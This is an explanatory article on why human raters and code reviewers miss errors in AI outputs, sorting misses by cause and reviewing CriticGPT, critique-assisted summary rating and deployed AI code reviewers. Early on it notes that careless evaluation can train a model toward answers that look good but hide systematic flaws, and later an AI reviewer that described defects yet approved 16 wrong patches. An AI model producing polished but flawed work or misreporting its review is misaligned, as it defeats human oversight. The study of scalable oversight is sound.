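# Why human evaluators miss errors in code and long-form answers: sorting the misses by cause

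## What is a missed error, and what can cause one?

An evaluator is a person who judges an AI system's output. Evaluators include raters paid by companies that build language models to compare and score answers, members of software teams who review AI-written code before the team adopts it, and individual developers who decide many times a day whether to accept a suggestion. They may miss an error because they lack a relevant fact, fail to follow the logic, or never read the line that contains it.

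Many people now work as paid raters. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers. Some of them grade chatbot conversations against written criteria, and others write the criteria. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

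Developers buy these judgements to train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs. Second, the developers combine the rankings where more than one person rated the same output. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any output, including outputs that no person has seen. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. If a rater overlooks a bug and ranks the buggy answer first, the mistake can therefore affect the scores of other outputs and what the language model learns from them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that if evaluators do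 not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good but contain systematic flaws.

RLHF is no longer the only part of this training. It is now used alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of correctness provides the reward (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert adds that nobody outside the labs knows how much of the latest models' preference data comes from human judgements and how much from AI. Errors that human evaluators miss still matter wherever no automatic check exists.

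Missed errors also matter outside of training, because people run the code they accept. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined AI responses during long coding sessions and found an error in roughly one in every four or five. Checkable facts were the most accurate component, with errors in about 6%. Reviewers also miss errors in ordinary software. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) catalogued 187 bugs from 173 pull requests (proposed code changes) that reviewers had approved and merged.

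### Errors and differences of taste

A missed error is a real error that an evaluator did not report in an output they examined. "Examined" applies to the output as a whole, so a reviewer who takes on a ten-file change and skips one file has still missed any bug in that file.

A missed error has to be a real error, and much of what raters disagree about has no right answer. Lambert contrasts choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which is a matter of preference, with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a correct answer. Coyne similarly distinguishes raters who supply evidence about a fact from raters whose preferences have authority of their own. Only raters of the first kind can miss an error in the sense meant here, so a rater who likes a long answer that a colleague finds tedious has not missed one.

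Disagreement between raters is therefore a poor way to find misses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were attributed to pure annotation error. Agreement is no more reliable, because two raters who lack the same fact can agree on the same wrong answer.

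A better test is whether someone can state the flaw and demonstrate it, with an input that makes the code fail or a source that contradicts the sentence. *VariErr NLI* (2024) applied a version of this test to a language task. Annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, then returned at least a month later to judge whether the explanations made sense, including their own. The study counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted the explanation, and kept minority labels that had defensible explanations. Naming the flaw also helps evaluators agree. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found much higher agreement on whether a review mentioned one specified bug than on the review's other qualities.

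Lambert points out that when raters rank answers, the one they choose is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. A rater who picks a flawed answer may have seen the flaw and judged the other answer worse, so we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the rater missed the flaw.

### Four steps, four kinds of miss

To report an error, an evaluator has to get through four steps, and each can fail.

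1. Look at the right part of the output, for the right kind of problem. In an inspection miss, the evaluator could have found the error but did not look at the relevant part, or did not look for that kind of problem.
2. Have the needed fact. In a knowledge miss, the evaluator lacks one, such as what a function does or whether a package exists.
3. Trace the logic. In a tracing miss, the evaluator has every needed fact but fails to follow the steps or combine the parts that reveal the error.
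4. Report the finding. In a reporting miss, the evaluator notices the problem but dismisses it or does not report it.

Radiology researchers have for decades sorted misses by the step that failed. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews work by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, who tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They called a miss a search error if the clinician's gaze never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if it landed only briefly, and a decision error if it lingered or returned. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the clinicians had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

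Looking at the right spot does not complete the first step, however. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, researchers put an image of a gorilla into a lung scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it. Those who missed it had looked at it for about a third of a second on average. The radiologists were searching for small, round, white nodules. By the definitions above, this is an inspection miss, although an eye tracker would record that they looked.

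Gaze also reveals little about the later steps. A clinician who stares at a shadow and moves on may not know what such a shadow means, may have reasoned badly about it, or may have decided it was not worth reporting. Telling these causes apart requires examining the case itself. Renfrew and co-authors did this in 1992 with 182 problem cases from a teaching hospital, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarises their categories. The most common were faulty reasoning and abnormalities that the radiologist simply missed. Lack of knowledge and poor communication were separate categories with fewer cases.

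Some evidence from code review bears on single steps. *First Come First Served* (2022) gave 106 participants a code change with two defects and varied the order of the files. The file's position affected how likely participants were to find one of the defects. Moving a file does not change what a reviewer knows about programming, so missing knowledge cannot explain that effect, but a failure to look and tiredness while tracing could both contribute. The reporting step has a clear parallel among AI reviewers. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one model at one setting accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews described the defect that should have stopped the patch. The model may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour in question. People can also notice a problem and then dismiss it, which a record of the final verdict would not show.

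### A path check and a discount

The first example comes from the study by McAleese and colleagues, who had hired contractors and AI models review code for OpenAI. A user wants a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file lies inside the directory "/safedir". The AI's answer converts the requested path to its full form and then applies this test:

```
absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir)
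```

The code looks careful because it blocks a standard trick for climbing out of a directory. If someone requests "/safedir/../etc/passwd", the conversion turns that path into "/etc/passwd" and the test rejects it. But `startswith` compares characters and ignores where a directory name ends. The path "/safedir_other/notes.txt" begins with the eight characters "/safedir", so the test passes and the function opens a file in a different directory.

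To see the flaw, an evaluator has to know one fact about an API, the set of functions through which a program uses a library or service, with rules about how to call them. An evaluator who knows how `startswith` treats a path can find the flaw in a few seconds, but one who assumes that it compares whole directory names can reread the line many times and still miss it. Such facts can be quite specific. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for its code-scanning tool, covers the same mistake in Java, where calling `startsWith` on a text string gives the faulty check and calling it on a path object gives a correct one. Adding a slash to the end of the directory name before comparing strings also works, but an evaluator has to know that the Java function that produces the full path leaves that slash off. Professional developers make the mistake too. GitLab's *IPX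 Allows Path Traversal via Prefix Matching Bypass* documents it in a real package.

The second example involves two functions, which may sit in different files.

```
def discount_for(customer):
    return 15

def final_price(price, discount):
    return price * (1 - discount)
```

The first function returns a discount of 15, meaning 15 per cent. The second expects a fraction, such as 0.15. For an item priced at 100, the correct result is 100 × (1 − 0.15) = 85, but the program computes 100 × (1 − 15) = −1,400. The evaluator doesn't need a manual or a specialist to find the error, because all the necessary information is on the page and the arithmetic is simple. But each function is reasonable on its own, so the evaluator has to read both and remember the 15 while reading the second. This puts a tiny load on working memory, the small mental store that holds items during reasoning.

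A bug makes some causes of a miss more likely than others, but it doesn't determine the cause, because different people can miss the same bug for different reasons. A reviewer who missed the discount bug because they opened only the file with `final_price` made an inspection miss. One who read both functions but never connected them made a tracing miss. A third who spotted the mismatch but kept quiet, assuming that some other function divides by 100, made a reporting miss. Likewise, lack of knowledge isn't the only reason someone might miss the bug in the path check. An expert who understands `startswith` can skim past it at the end of a long day.

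The same applies to long prose answers. An evaluator needs to know the correct date to catch a wrong one in a history essay. If the essay's conclusion contradicts its third paragraph, the evaluator has to compare the two passages to notice.

### Why the cause matters

One miss can have several causes. A reviewer may skim the path check and also misunderstand `startswith`, in which case neither reading more closely nor knowing how `startswith` works would have been enough on its own to catch the error. The steps also influence one another, because what reviewers know affects what they read closely. Developers who have seen the prefix flaw before slow down when `startswith` appears next to a directory name, but others see no reason to.

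Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time, given success at the steps before it. The evaluator would then report about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and miss about a third. Perfect knowledge would raise the share reported to only 73%, because the success rate at each of the other three steps would still be 90%. Whatever the actual rates, improving one step cannot recover the errors missed at another.

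Researchers sometimes give each miss a single label by checking the steps in order. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, assigned each miss to the first category that fitted: the reviewer never opened a relevant file, opened one but filed no finding, filed findings only elsewhere, or reported something in the right file with the wrong explanation. This method is tidy and repeatable, but it records only the earliest failure. A reviewer who never opened the file might not have understood it either.

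The right remedy depends on the cause of the miss. An evaluator who lacks a fact needs to look it up in the documentation or ask an expert. One who fails to trace the logic needs to check it in small pieces (decomposition) or run the code. Running the discount code once produces a price of −1,400. Running the path check helps less, because it handles ordinary test files correctly and only someone who already suspects the flaw will try "/safedir_other". An evaluator who doesn't look needs more time or a prompt, such as a checklist item about file access. For a reporting miss, the natural remedy to try is clearer rules about what counts as a defect.

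Standard advice does not always separate these cases. For raters who prefer a fluent wrong answer, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval of sources. All three mainly supply knowledge, so they would do little for a rater who had every fact but lost track of the argument halfway through, or for an expert who only skimmed the answer.

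A critique is a written comment, by a person or a model, that points out a specific flaw in an answer. It can help a reviewer at several steps at once. Saunders and colleagues based their case for critiques on the observation that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A good critique of the path check would point to the line, explain that `startswith` ignores directory boundaries, and give "/safedir_other" as a path that gets through. If the reviewer then agrees that the code is unsafe, any of these three pieces of information could have been what they were missing.

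## What do code reviewers miss that a model-written critique finds?

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of Python code and compared them with critiques by the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long surpassed, so the results for models no longer describe current ones. The results for people are less dated, because the contractors worked under good conditions and still overlooked bugs that the models reported.

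A shortage of time or tools probably explains little of what the contractors missed. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline any task. They declined only 4%, typically because a task was not in English or was broken. The code was also short. The researchers took answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline that were at least half Python, kept the largest block of code and discarded the surrounding text. In the training data, the average answer was 300 to 400 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly a screenful.

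### Inserting a bug and scoring the review

Researchers can count the bugs reviewers miss only if they know which bugs are there. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, then write an explanation of each bug as if they had just caught it in code review.

One example in the paper starts from a function that makes a list of n empty lists:

```
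def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the second line:

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

With n set to 3, both versions return a value that prints as three empty lists. But the original builds three separate lists, while the edited version builds one list and refers to it three times. If a program then adds the number 1 to the first list, the original gives `[[1], [], []]` and the edited version gives `[[1], [1], [1]]`. A reviewer who runs the function once and looks at the output will see nothing wrong.

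The researchers also used a critic model to make the bugs harder to find. Contractors ran it three times on the code they had edited, and if it caught the bug every time, they were supposed to try a trickier one. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both themselves and the critics to spot. They replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ordinary ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

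Other contractors and the models then reviewed code with inserted bugs. The researchers measured whether each review pointed out the inserted bug, which they called critique-bug inclusion. A contractor saw a description of the bug next to four critiques of the same code, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each one from 1 (definitely missed the bug) to 7 (definitely included it). In the evaluation, nobody scored their own critique.

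The measure uses only the written review, so a reviewer who noticed the shared list but thought it too minor to mention gets the same score as one who never read the line.

### What the models caught

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which the researchers only prompted to write a critique, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the catch rates in a bar chart without giving percentages. Contractors who compared critiques of these bugs preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

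CriticGPT had an advantage here, since most of its training examples were inserted bugs of the same kind. ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the contractors. The rule for making bugs subtle should also have worked against the models, because it favoured bugs that a model had missed at least once. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" accepts that some people could surely outperform the models, and limits its claim to the experienced contractors OpenAI was using.

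The gap narrowed on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. This second set consisted of answers that a contractor had given a low score while pointing out a clear problem. On this set, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone in 60.4%, and CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The last figure is the "63%" in OpenAI's public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), and is easy to confuse with the 62.8% for CriticGPT against people.

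These are preference rates, so they don't measure how many bugs anyone missed. A contractor might prefer a critique because it identifies more bugs or because its explanations are clearer.

The naturally occurring bugs are real model errors, but a person had already caught every one of them, so the set is easier than average and excludes the errors that people overlook. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch, but they reflect what a contractor could think of when asked to be devious. McAleese and colleagues name this difference between the two sets as a key limitation. As a result of it, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

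### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

Another experiment in the study comes closer to how reviewers miss errors in ordinary work. CriticGPT critiqued a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critique raised a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first had called flawless.

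The two percentages describe different groups of answers, so they don't establish a fourfold improvement. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had raised a problem, and those were probably worse than average. The 6% covers flawless-rated answers without that filter. Suppose the critic had raised a problem in 250 out of 1,000 answers. Contractors would then have confirmed 60 serious problems, or 6% of the thousand, the same rate the second reader achieved alone. If the critic had flagged 500, the figure would be 12%. The critique may also have influenced the people who read it, since critics sometimes invent problems.

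Even so, the experiment found hundreds of errors that a paid rater had missed. A cleaner version would give the same flagged answers to two groups of raters, one with the critique and one without. It would also help show why the first raters missed the errors. If their attention lapsed at random, a second rater without the critique should find many of the errors. If raters tend to lack the same facts or skim the same passages, a second rater would mostly miss the same errors, and a critique would add more. The published figures can't separate these possibilities.

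### Why the contractors fell short

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques "in some detail" to find out why the contractors caught fewer bugs. They name three reasons, which in their view account for most of the shortfall, and they put them in order of importance:

1. The contractors wrote shorter reviews.
2. They sometimes lacked domain knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.
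3. Some of the inserted bugs were simply hard to spot.

This ranking is one of the few direct statements about causes from people who had access to the reviews, but it is only their judgement. They did not assign each missed bug to a category, so the order isn't based on counts, and no second reader checked it. The reasons also overlap. A bug can be hard to spot because it depends on an unfamiliar library, and a reviewer who doesn't know the library will also have less to write about.

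The first reason, that contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model despite the fifty minutes, describes the review more than it explains the miss. They may have stopped looking once they had found something to report, or never checked for certain kinds of problem, which would make these inspection misses. They may also have noticed more than they wrote down. When the same pool of contractors compared critiques, their instructions told them to favour concise critiques and avoid nitpicks. Contractors who had absorbed that standard may well have left out a doubtful point when reviewing code, and if that point was the inserted bug, the result would be a reporting miss. Or they may have had nothing more to write because they did not recognise the problem.

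Across models, critiques that made more claims were also more likely to include any given bug. The researchers used this in a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each for quality and added a bonus for every passage of code it singled out. At the standard setting, CriticGPT commented on four passages on average. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but contained more false or trivial complaints. Human critiques contained far fewer of both than the models' critiques did. Some of the models' advantage therefore came from flagging more possible problems, and a contractor who had listed every suspicion would probably have scored better on critique-bug inclusion.

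The second reason is the clearest evidence of knowledge misses in the study. The reviewers had manuals and could decline a task, but they rarely declined one, and hardly ever because the subject was unfamiliar. Many probably did not realise they were missing anything. A reviewer who wrongly believes that `[[]] * n` makes separate lists, for example, has no reason to check the manual.

A sample critique in the paper's appendix shows how much a reviewer may need to know about a library. The code encrypts a message with `encrypt_and_digest`, which returns the encrypted text and a tag, but the program discards the tag. CriticGPT flagged that without the tag, the recipient cannot verify that nobody has altered the message. It also flagged the name under which the program imports the library. The authors warn that at least one of the comments on this code is wrong. A reviewer who knows the library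 can quickly tell the real problem from the false one, but others would struggle to judge either comment, let alone notice the problem with the tag unaided.

The third reason, that a bug is hard to spot, doesn't always mean the bug takes long to trace. The shared-list bug takes up one line, and finding it requires knowing one fact about Python, not holding several steps in working memory. Other bugs are hard to spot because they affect only unusual inputs, or because the wrong code looks like a familiar pattern. Some surely did require a long chain of reasoning, but the authors don't say how many. The procedure for making bugs subtle doesn't help estimate the number, because it selected bugs that a model sometimes missed, and a model may miss a bug for different reasons than a person does.

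The experiments with human-machine teams fit all three reasons. Contractors in these teams edited a critique that CriticGPT had already written. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. A critique can help at several steps at once, so the improvement alone isn't enough to tell which of the three shortfalls the critique made up for.

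### Competition problems and the missing long bugs

In an experiment by McAleese and colleagues, model-written critiques made no statistically significant difference to how accurately contractors picked the correct solution from a pair. The experiment used hard competitive programming problems, for which a test suite can establish whether a solution works. The researchers sampled solutions from ChatGPT until they had pairs in which one passed and one failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to choose without running any code, and some saw a critique of each solution. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder.

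This is weak evidence about tracing. Competition problems usually state all their rules and need little beyond the basics of the language, so a reviewer has to follow the algorithm and can't get far by knowing a library. But the critics failed to find the bugs, so their critiques can't show whether people would have understood one that identified the bug. The authors suspect the critics failed because many samples were drawn to get a working solution to each problem, while only one critique, from an early critic without the search procedure, was used to examine it. The contractors also had less than half the usual time and could not execute the code, and either change could have hurt them on any sort of bug.

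The main experiments contain little that could fill this gap, because all the code came as single snippets, with no other files or repository to search. The paper notes that real bugs can be spread across many lines and hard to pin down, and that the study did not investigate such bugs. OpenAI likewise describes the work as focused on errors that a reviewer can point out in one place. The critique format, a quoted passage with a comment attached, also suits bugs with a single location. The discount error from the previous section, in which one function returns 15 and another expects 0.15, could have appeared only if both functions were in the same snippet.

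The study under-sampled tracing misses. If it had counted misses by cause and found far more knowledge misses than tracing misses, the choice of code would have caused part of the difference. That ranking would apply to short, self-contained Python, not to a change that touches ten files.

### Model reviewers at work since 2025

Laboratories have since moved model critics from the rating pipeline into everyday software development. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on every internal pull request. The post calls CriticGPT, an earlier critic that Trębacz also worked on, unsuitable for practical deployment.

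The largest technical change is that model reviewers can now search the whole repository and run code. Most earlier attempts gave a model only the "diff", the lines that a change adds or removes, sometimes with a little surrounding code. With repository access and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further. These results are about models, but a person who reads only the diff has the same handicap. Whether a changed line is correct may depend on a function in a file that nobody edited, and a reviewer who never opens that file lacks both a fact and part of the logic needed to judge the line.

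OpenAI also changed its mind about how much a reviewer should report. In 2024 its researchers looked for longer critiques that would catch more. The deployed reviewer makes a comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the cost, according to this formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that fixing a bug now would save 120 minutes later, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does 30 minutes' worth of damage to the developer's work and trust. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected value of 60 − 15 − 15 = 30 minutes, so the reviewer should post it. At a 20% chance, the value is 24 − 15 − 24 = −15 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it. The designers accept that the reviewer will withhold some real bugs so that developers will read the comments it does post. They warn that teams could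 start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

The reported results come from deployment, where by October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues also measured how many known issues the reviewer could find with different amounts of computation, and it found more of them in human-written code than in Codex's. But people had already confirmed every issue in that test, as they had with the naturally occurring bugs of 2024.

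None of these figures measures how often human reviewers miss errors, because nobody reviewed the same changes without the model. A developer who fixes a bug after a comment might have found it anyway, and a comment that the developer ignores may still be right. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge review comments on code that was not theirs. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own code, then discovered after an hour of digging that the model was right. A quick verdict on a comment is therefore weak evidence of whether the comment is right.

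Anthropic uses a similar tool, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and verify what they find. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, reports findings on 84% of the company's pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues each. For pull requests with under 50 changed lines, it reports findings on 31%, averaging 0.5 issues. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. According to InfoQ (2026), the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool.

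Before the tool arrived, about five in six pull requests went through without a substantive comment, a pattern similar to the short reviews of 2024. Many of those pull requests may have had nothing wrong, so this isn't a count of misses, but it suggests that professional reviewers often write very little about code that matters to their employer.

Two of the company's examples are more informative about causes. In the first, an engineer made a one-line change to a live service, the kind that normally gets quick approval. According to Anthropic, the change would have broken authentication, and the engineer would not have caught the problem alone. The short, routine-looking diff suggests an inspection miss, although the engineer may also not have known what the line affected. In the second, from the open-source storage project TrueNAS, the tool found an existing bug in code next to the change.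 A person who checks only the changed lines would miss that bug, however much they knew.

Model reviewers also miss bugs. The vendor Tenki describes a bug that Anthropic merged into its own product. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the pull requests that introduced it, Opus 4.7 found the bug with the full repository available, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) examines logs of 51 reviews in which a second model checked a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. The logs come from one developer and the changes may not be typical, but they are a reminder that a model does not find every bug that people miss.

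Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers a different kind of bug from those that dominated the CriticGPT study. These bugs violate implicit rules about how the software should work, and they rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. When a human reviewer misses such a bug, it can be a knowledge miss even if the reviewer knows every library involved, because the project's developers never wrote down the rule that the code breaks.

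People are doing less of the reviewing. Claude now writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) explains that the team tries to minimize human review time without increasing the number of incidents or reverted changes. A classifier rates the risk of each change and decides how many people must approve it, sometimes none. According to paddo, the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team reverted fell by over 40%. That share only reflects errors that somebody noticed, so undetected bugs could still be accumulating.

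The people who remain in the process may also know less about the code they review. The Claude Code team has said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). The contractors of 2024 could have looked up the facts they lacked about Python libraries in a manual, but there may be no manual for a reviewer who doesn't know how their own system fits together.

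## What do raters miss in long-form answers?

Raters can't test a long prose answer by running it, as they can a program, so they have to compare it with a source text, search results, or what they already know. Not knowing a fact can explain few of the errors a rater misses when the source text is on their screen, and many more when they have only the answer.

### Summaries with the source at hand

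Saunders and colleagues gave raters a passage and asked them to find flaws in a short summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. The experiment took place at OpenAI in 2022 and used models that are now long obsolete. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news), and were about 1,500 to 2,900 words long (2,048 to 3,840 tokens).

For each question, the researchers used three summaries. Their best model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead the reader. Other contractors then looked for flaws in each summary, either without help or with eight model-written critiques. A different contractor worked in each of the six conditions, always on a passage they had not seen before. Contractors with critiques could adopt one with a click and then edit it, though they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

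The misleading summaries served the same purpose as inserted bugs in code. The contractors who wrote them aimed for severe flaws that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to find. Some summaries contradicted a part of the passage that was hard to locate, or a fact that the passage only implied. Others left out an important detail that a reader could easily overlook. Each writer wrote down a criticism of the intended flaw and later checked whether the other contractors had made it.

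Contractors working alone made the intended criticism 27% of the time. With the model's critiques they made it 45% of the time, so they still missed more than half of the intended flaws. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points.

Contractors found something to criticise in 54% of the model-written summaries when working alone and in 78% when shown critiques. Their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with the critiques. These figures are a weaker measure of misses because they count any summary that drew a criticism, valid or not, and a contractor who sees eight critiques might adopt a bad one. On the misleading summaries, at least, the researchers judged similar shares of the criticisms valid, 73% without assistance and 71% with it.

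Missing world knowledge probably explains little of the 27%. The passages were mostly for general readers, the contractors were fluent in English, and the intended flaws either contradicted the passage or omitted something in it. Contractors could have read any detail they didn't know in the passage, so if they lacked a fact only because they skipped the page containing it, that counts as an inspection miss.

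The instructions may have encouraged such misses. The researchers told contractors to read only as much of the text as they needed to write their criticisms. They also set no time limit and asked contractors to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. These instructions conflict, because a contractor has to read the whole passage to be sure that a summary leaves nothing out. Contractors could not safely rely on keyword searches either, since the researchers had asked for topics that required more than that.

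Omissions were also a large share of the flaws. Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing information, and these criticisms increased the most when contractors had help. Criticisms of accuracy rose less. Unlike a false statement, an omission leaves no sentence in the summary to check, so the rater has to read the passage, decide what belongs to the topic, and compare that with the summary. A rater who skips the relevant paragraph makes an inspection miss, and one who reads it but fails to connect it with the topic makes a tracing miss. Neither miss happens because the rater lacks an outside fact. Some omissions are partly a matter of taste, because readers can disagree about which details a short summary needs.

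Some misses still depend on what the rater knows. In one example from the paper, a narrator describes a quiet, hard-working king, and the model's summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the setting is a video game. The clue comes at the end of the paper's excerpt, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve". A rater has to read that far and know that Minecraft is a game.

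Small studies of fact-checking also describe people who had evidence and still made mistakes. In *VERISCORE* (2024), annotators judged whether search results supported claims from long answers. They disagreed on nine items, and the paper lists several causes. Sometimes an annotator had misread something, such as a name. Sometimes annotators interpreted the wording differently, for example "can" in the claim and "could" in the evidence. Some claims were long and complex, and some evidence supported the claim only through an intermediate step, which one annotator overlooked. The paper does not list missing knowledge as a cause, and a difference over wording may not be a miss at all. Nine items are too few to show how common each cause is.

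In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), annotators also disagreed about whether the evidence supported a claim that the pharaoh Ramesses III established stability. Some accepted the claim because articles said that he had defended Egypt against external threats. Others replied that defending a country is not the same as making it stable.

Raters who can't find something in a long source may also mark a correct statement as an error. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in short highlights by comparing them with longer descriptions. Experts who reviewed a sample found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The authors suspect that workers marked information as false when they couldn't find it quickly. Workers who do this would also catch many invented statements without checking them, so a high catch rate doesn't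 prove careful reading.

### Answers that raters have to check for themselves

Raters who must find their own sources can miss an error because they don't know the relevant fact and don't find it. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues introduced an automated checker that splits a long answer into separate facts and searches the web for each. Findeis, Weers and colleagues adapted the checker and ran their own comparison in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). They write that Wei and colleagues reported that the original checker sometimes outperformed non-expert human annotators.

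Findeis and colleagues had a model write two long factual answers to each question, then inserted errors into one of them by hand. Three non-expert annotators chose the answer they thought was better or declared a tie. They declared a tie in 18% of judgements. In the rest, they chose the answer without inserted errors 76.83% of the time, so they chose the one with inserted errors in about 19% of all judgements.

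The 63 correct choices overstate how often the annotators noticed an error, because someone who notices nothing can still guess correctly. If the 19 wrong choices were all guesses, and guesses split evenly, then about 19 of the correct choices were guesses too, and the annotators noticed the errors in only about 44 of the 100 cases. This estimate is rough because the answer without inserted errors may have contained the model's own mistakes, and an annotator who spotted one had a good reason to choose the other answer.

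Findeis and colleagues think time limits and fatigue may have affected the annotators, but they did not test this. They also warn that an annotator can easily overlook one false statement among many and judge by the writing style instead.

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study done for Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues recruited 475 crowd workers to rate 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. The workers judged one sentence at a time, which gives style less influence on the ratings. They could research online, and they rated about 25 sentences an hour. Their ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine. Both figures count false alarms, as well as misses, as errors.

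The researchers also took a majority vote of the ratings for each sentence, about 5.5 on average, but it was correct only 80.6% of the time. If each worker had an independent 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time, so the workers' mistakes must have clustered on the same sentences. Shared gaps in knowledge or shared habits of skimming could produce such clusters, but random lapses of attention would not. Some of the reference labels, which also came from human raters, may have been wrong too.

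Some further results are consistent with raters missing errors because they lack facts. Jain and colleagues let an AI judge the sentences it was confident about and left the rest to people. This combination was correct 89.3% of the time when people worked alone and 91.3% when they saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its verdict. But a well-chosen quotation also shows a rater where to look, so the gain may not come from the facts alone. As the workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them.

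In other datasets, raters who barely tried account for most of the errors. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examines public statements that crowd workers had judged differently from professional fact-checkers. Workers who answered at random produced 27 of the 186 judgements examined in the first batch, but 166 of the 220 in the fourth. The remaining errors in the first three batches seemed to depend on the statement being judged. Studies of why raters miss errors need to remove the random answers first, or carelessness will obscure the other causes.

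### Medical experts who flagged the fewest errors

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found that experts missed more errors than other raters, which suggests that a lack of knowledge did not cause most misses. Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical experts, students in medical training and AI researchers then marked errors in each section of the answers, which had about eight sections on average.

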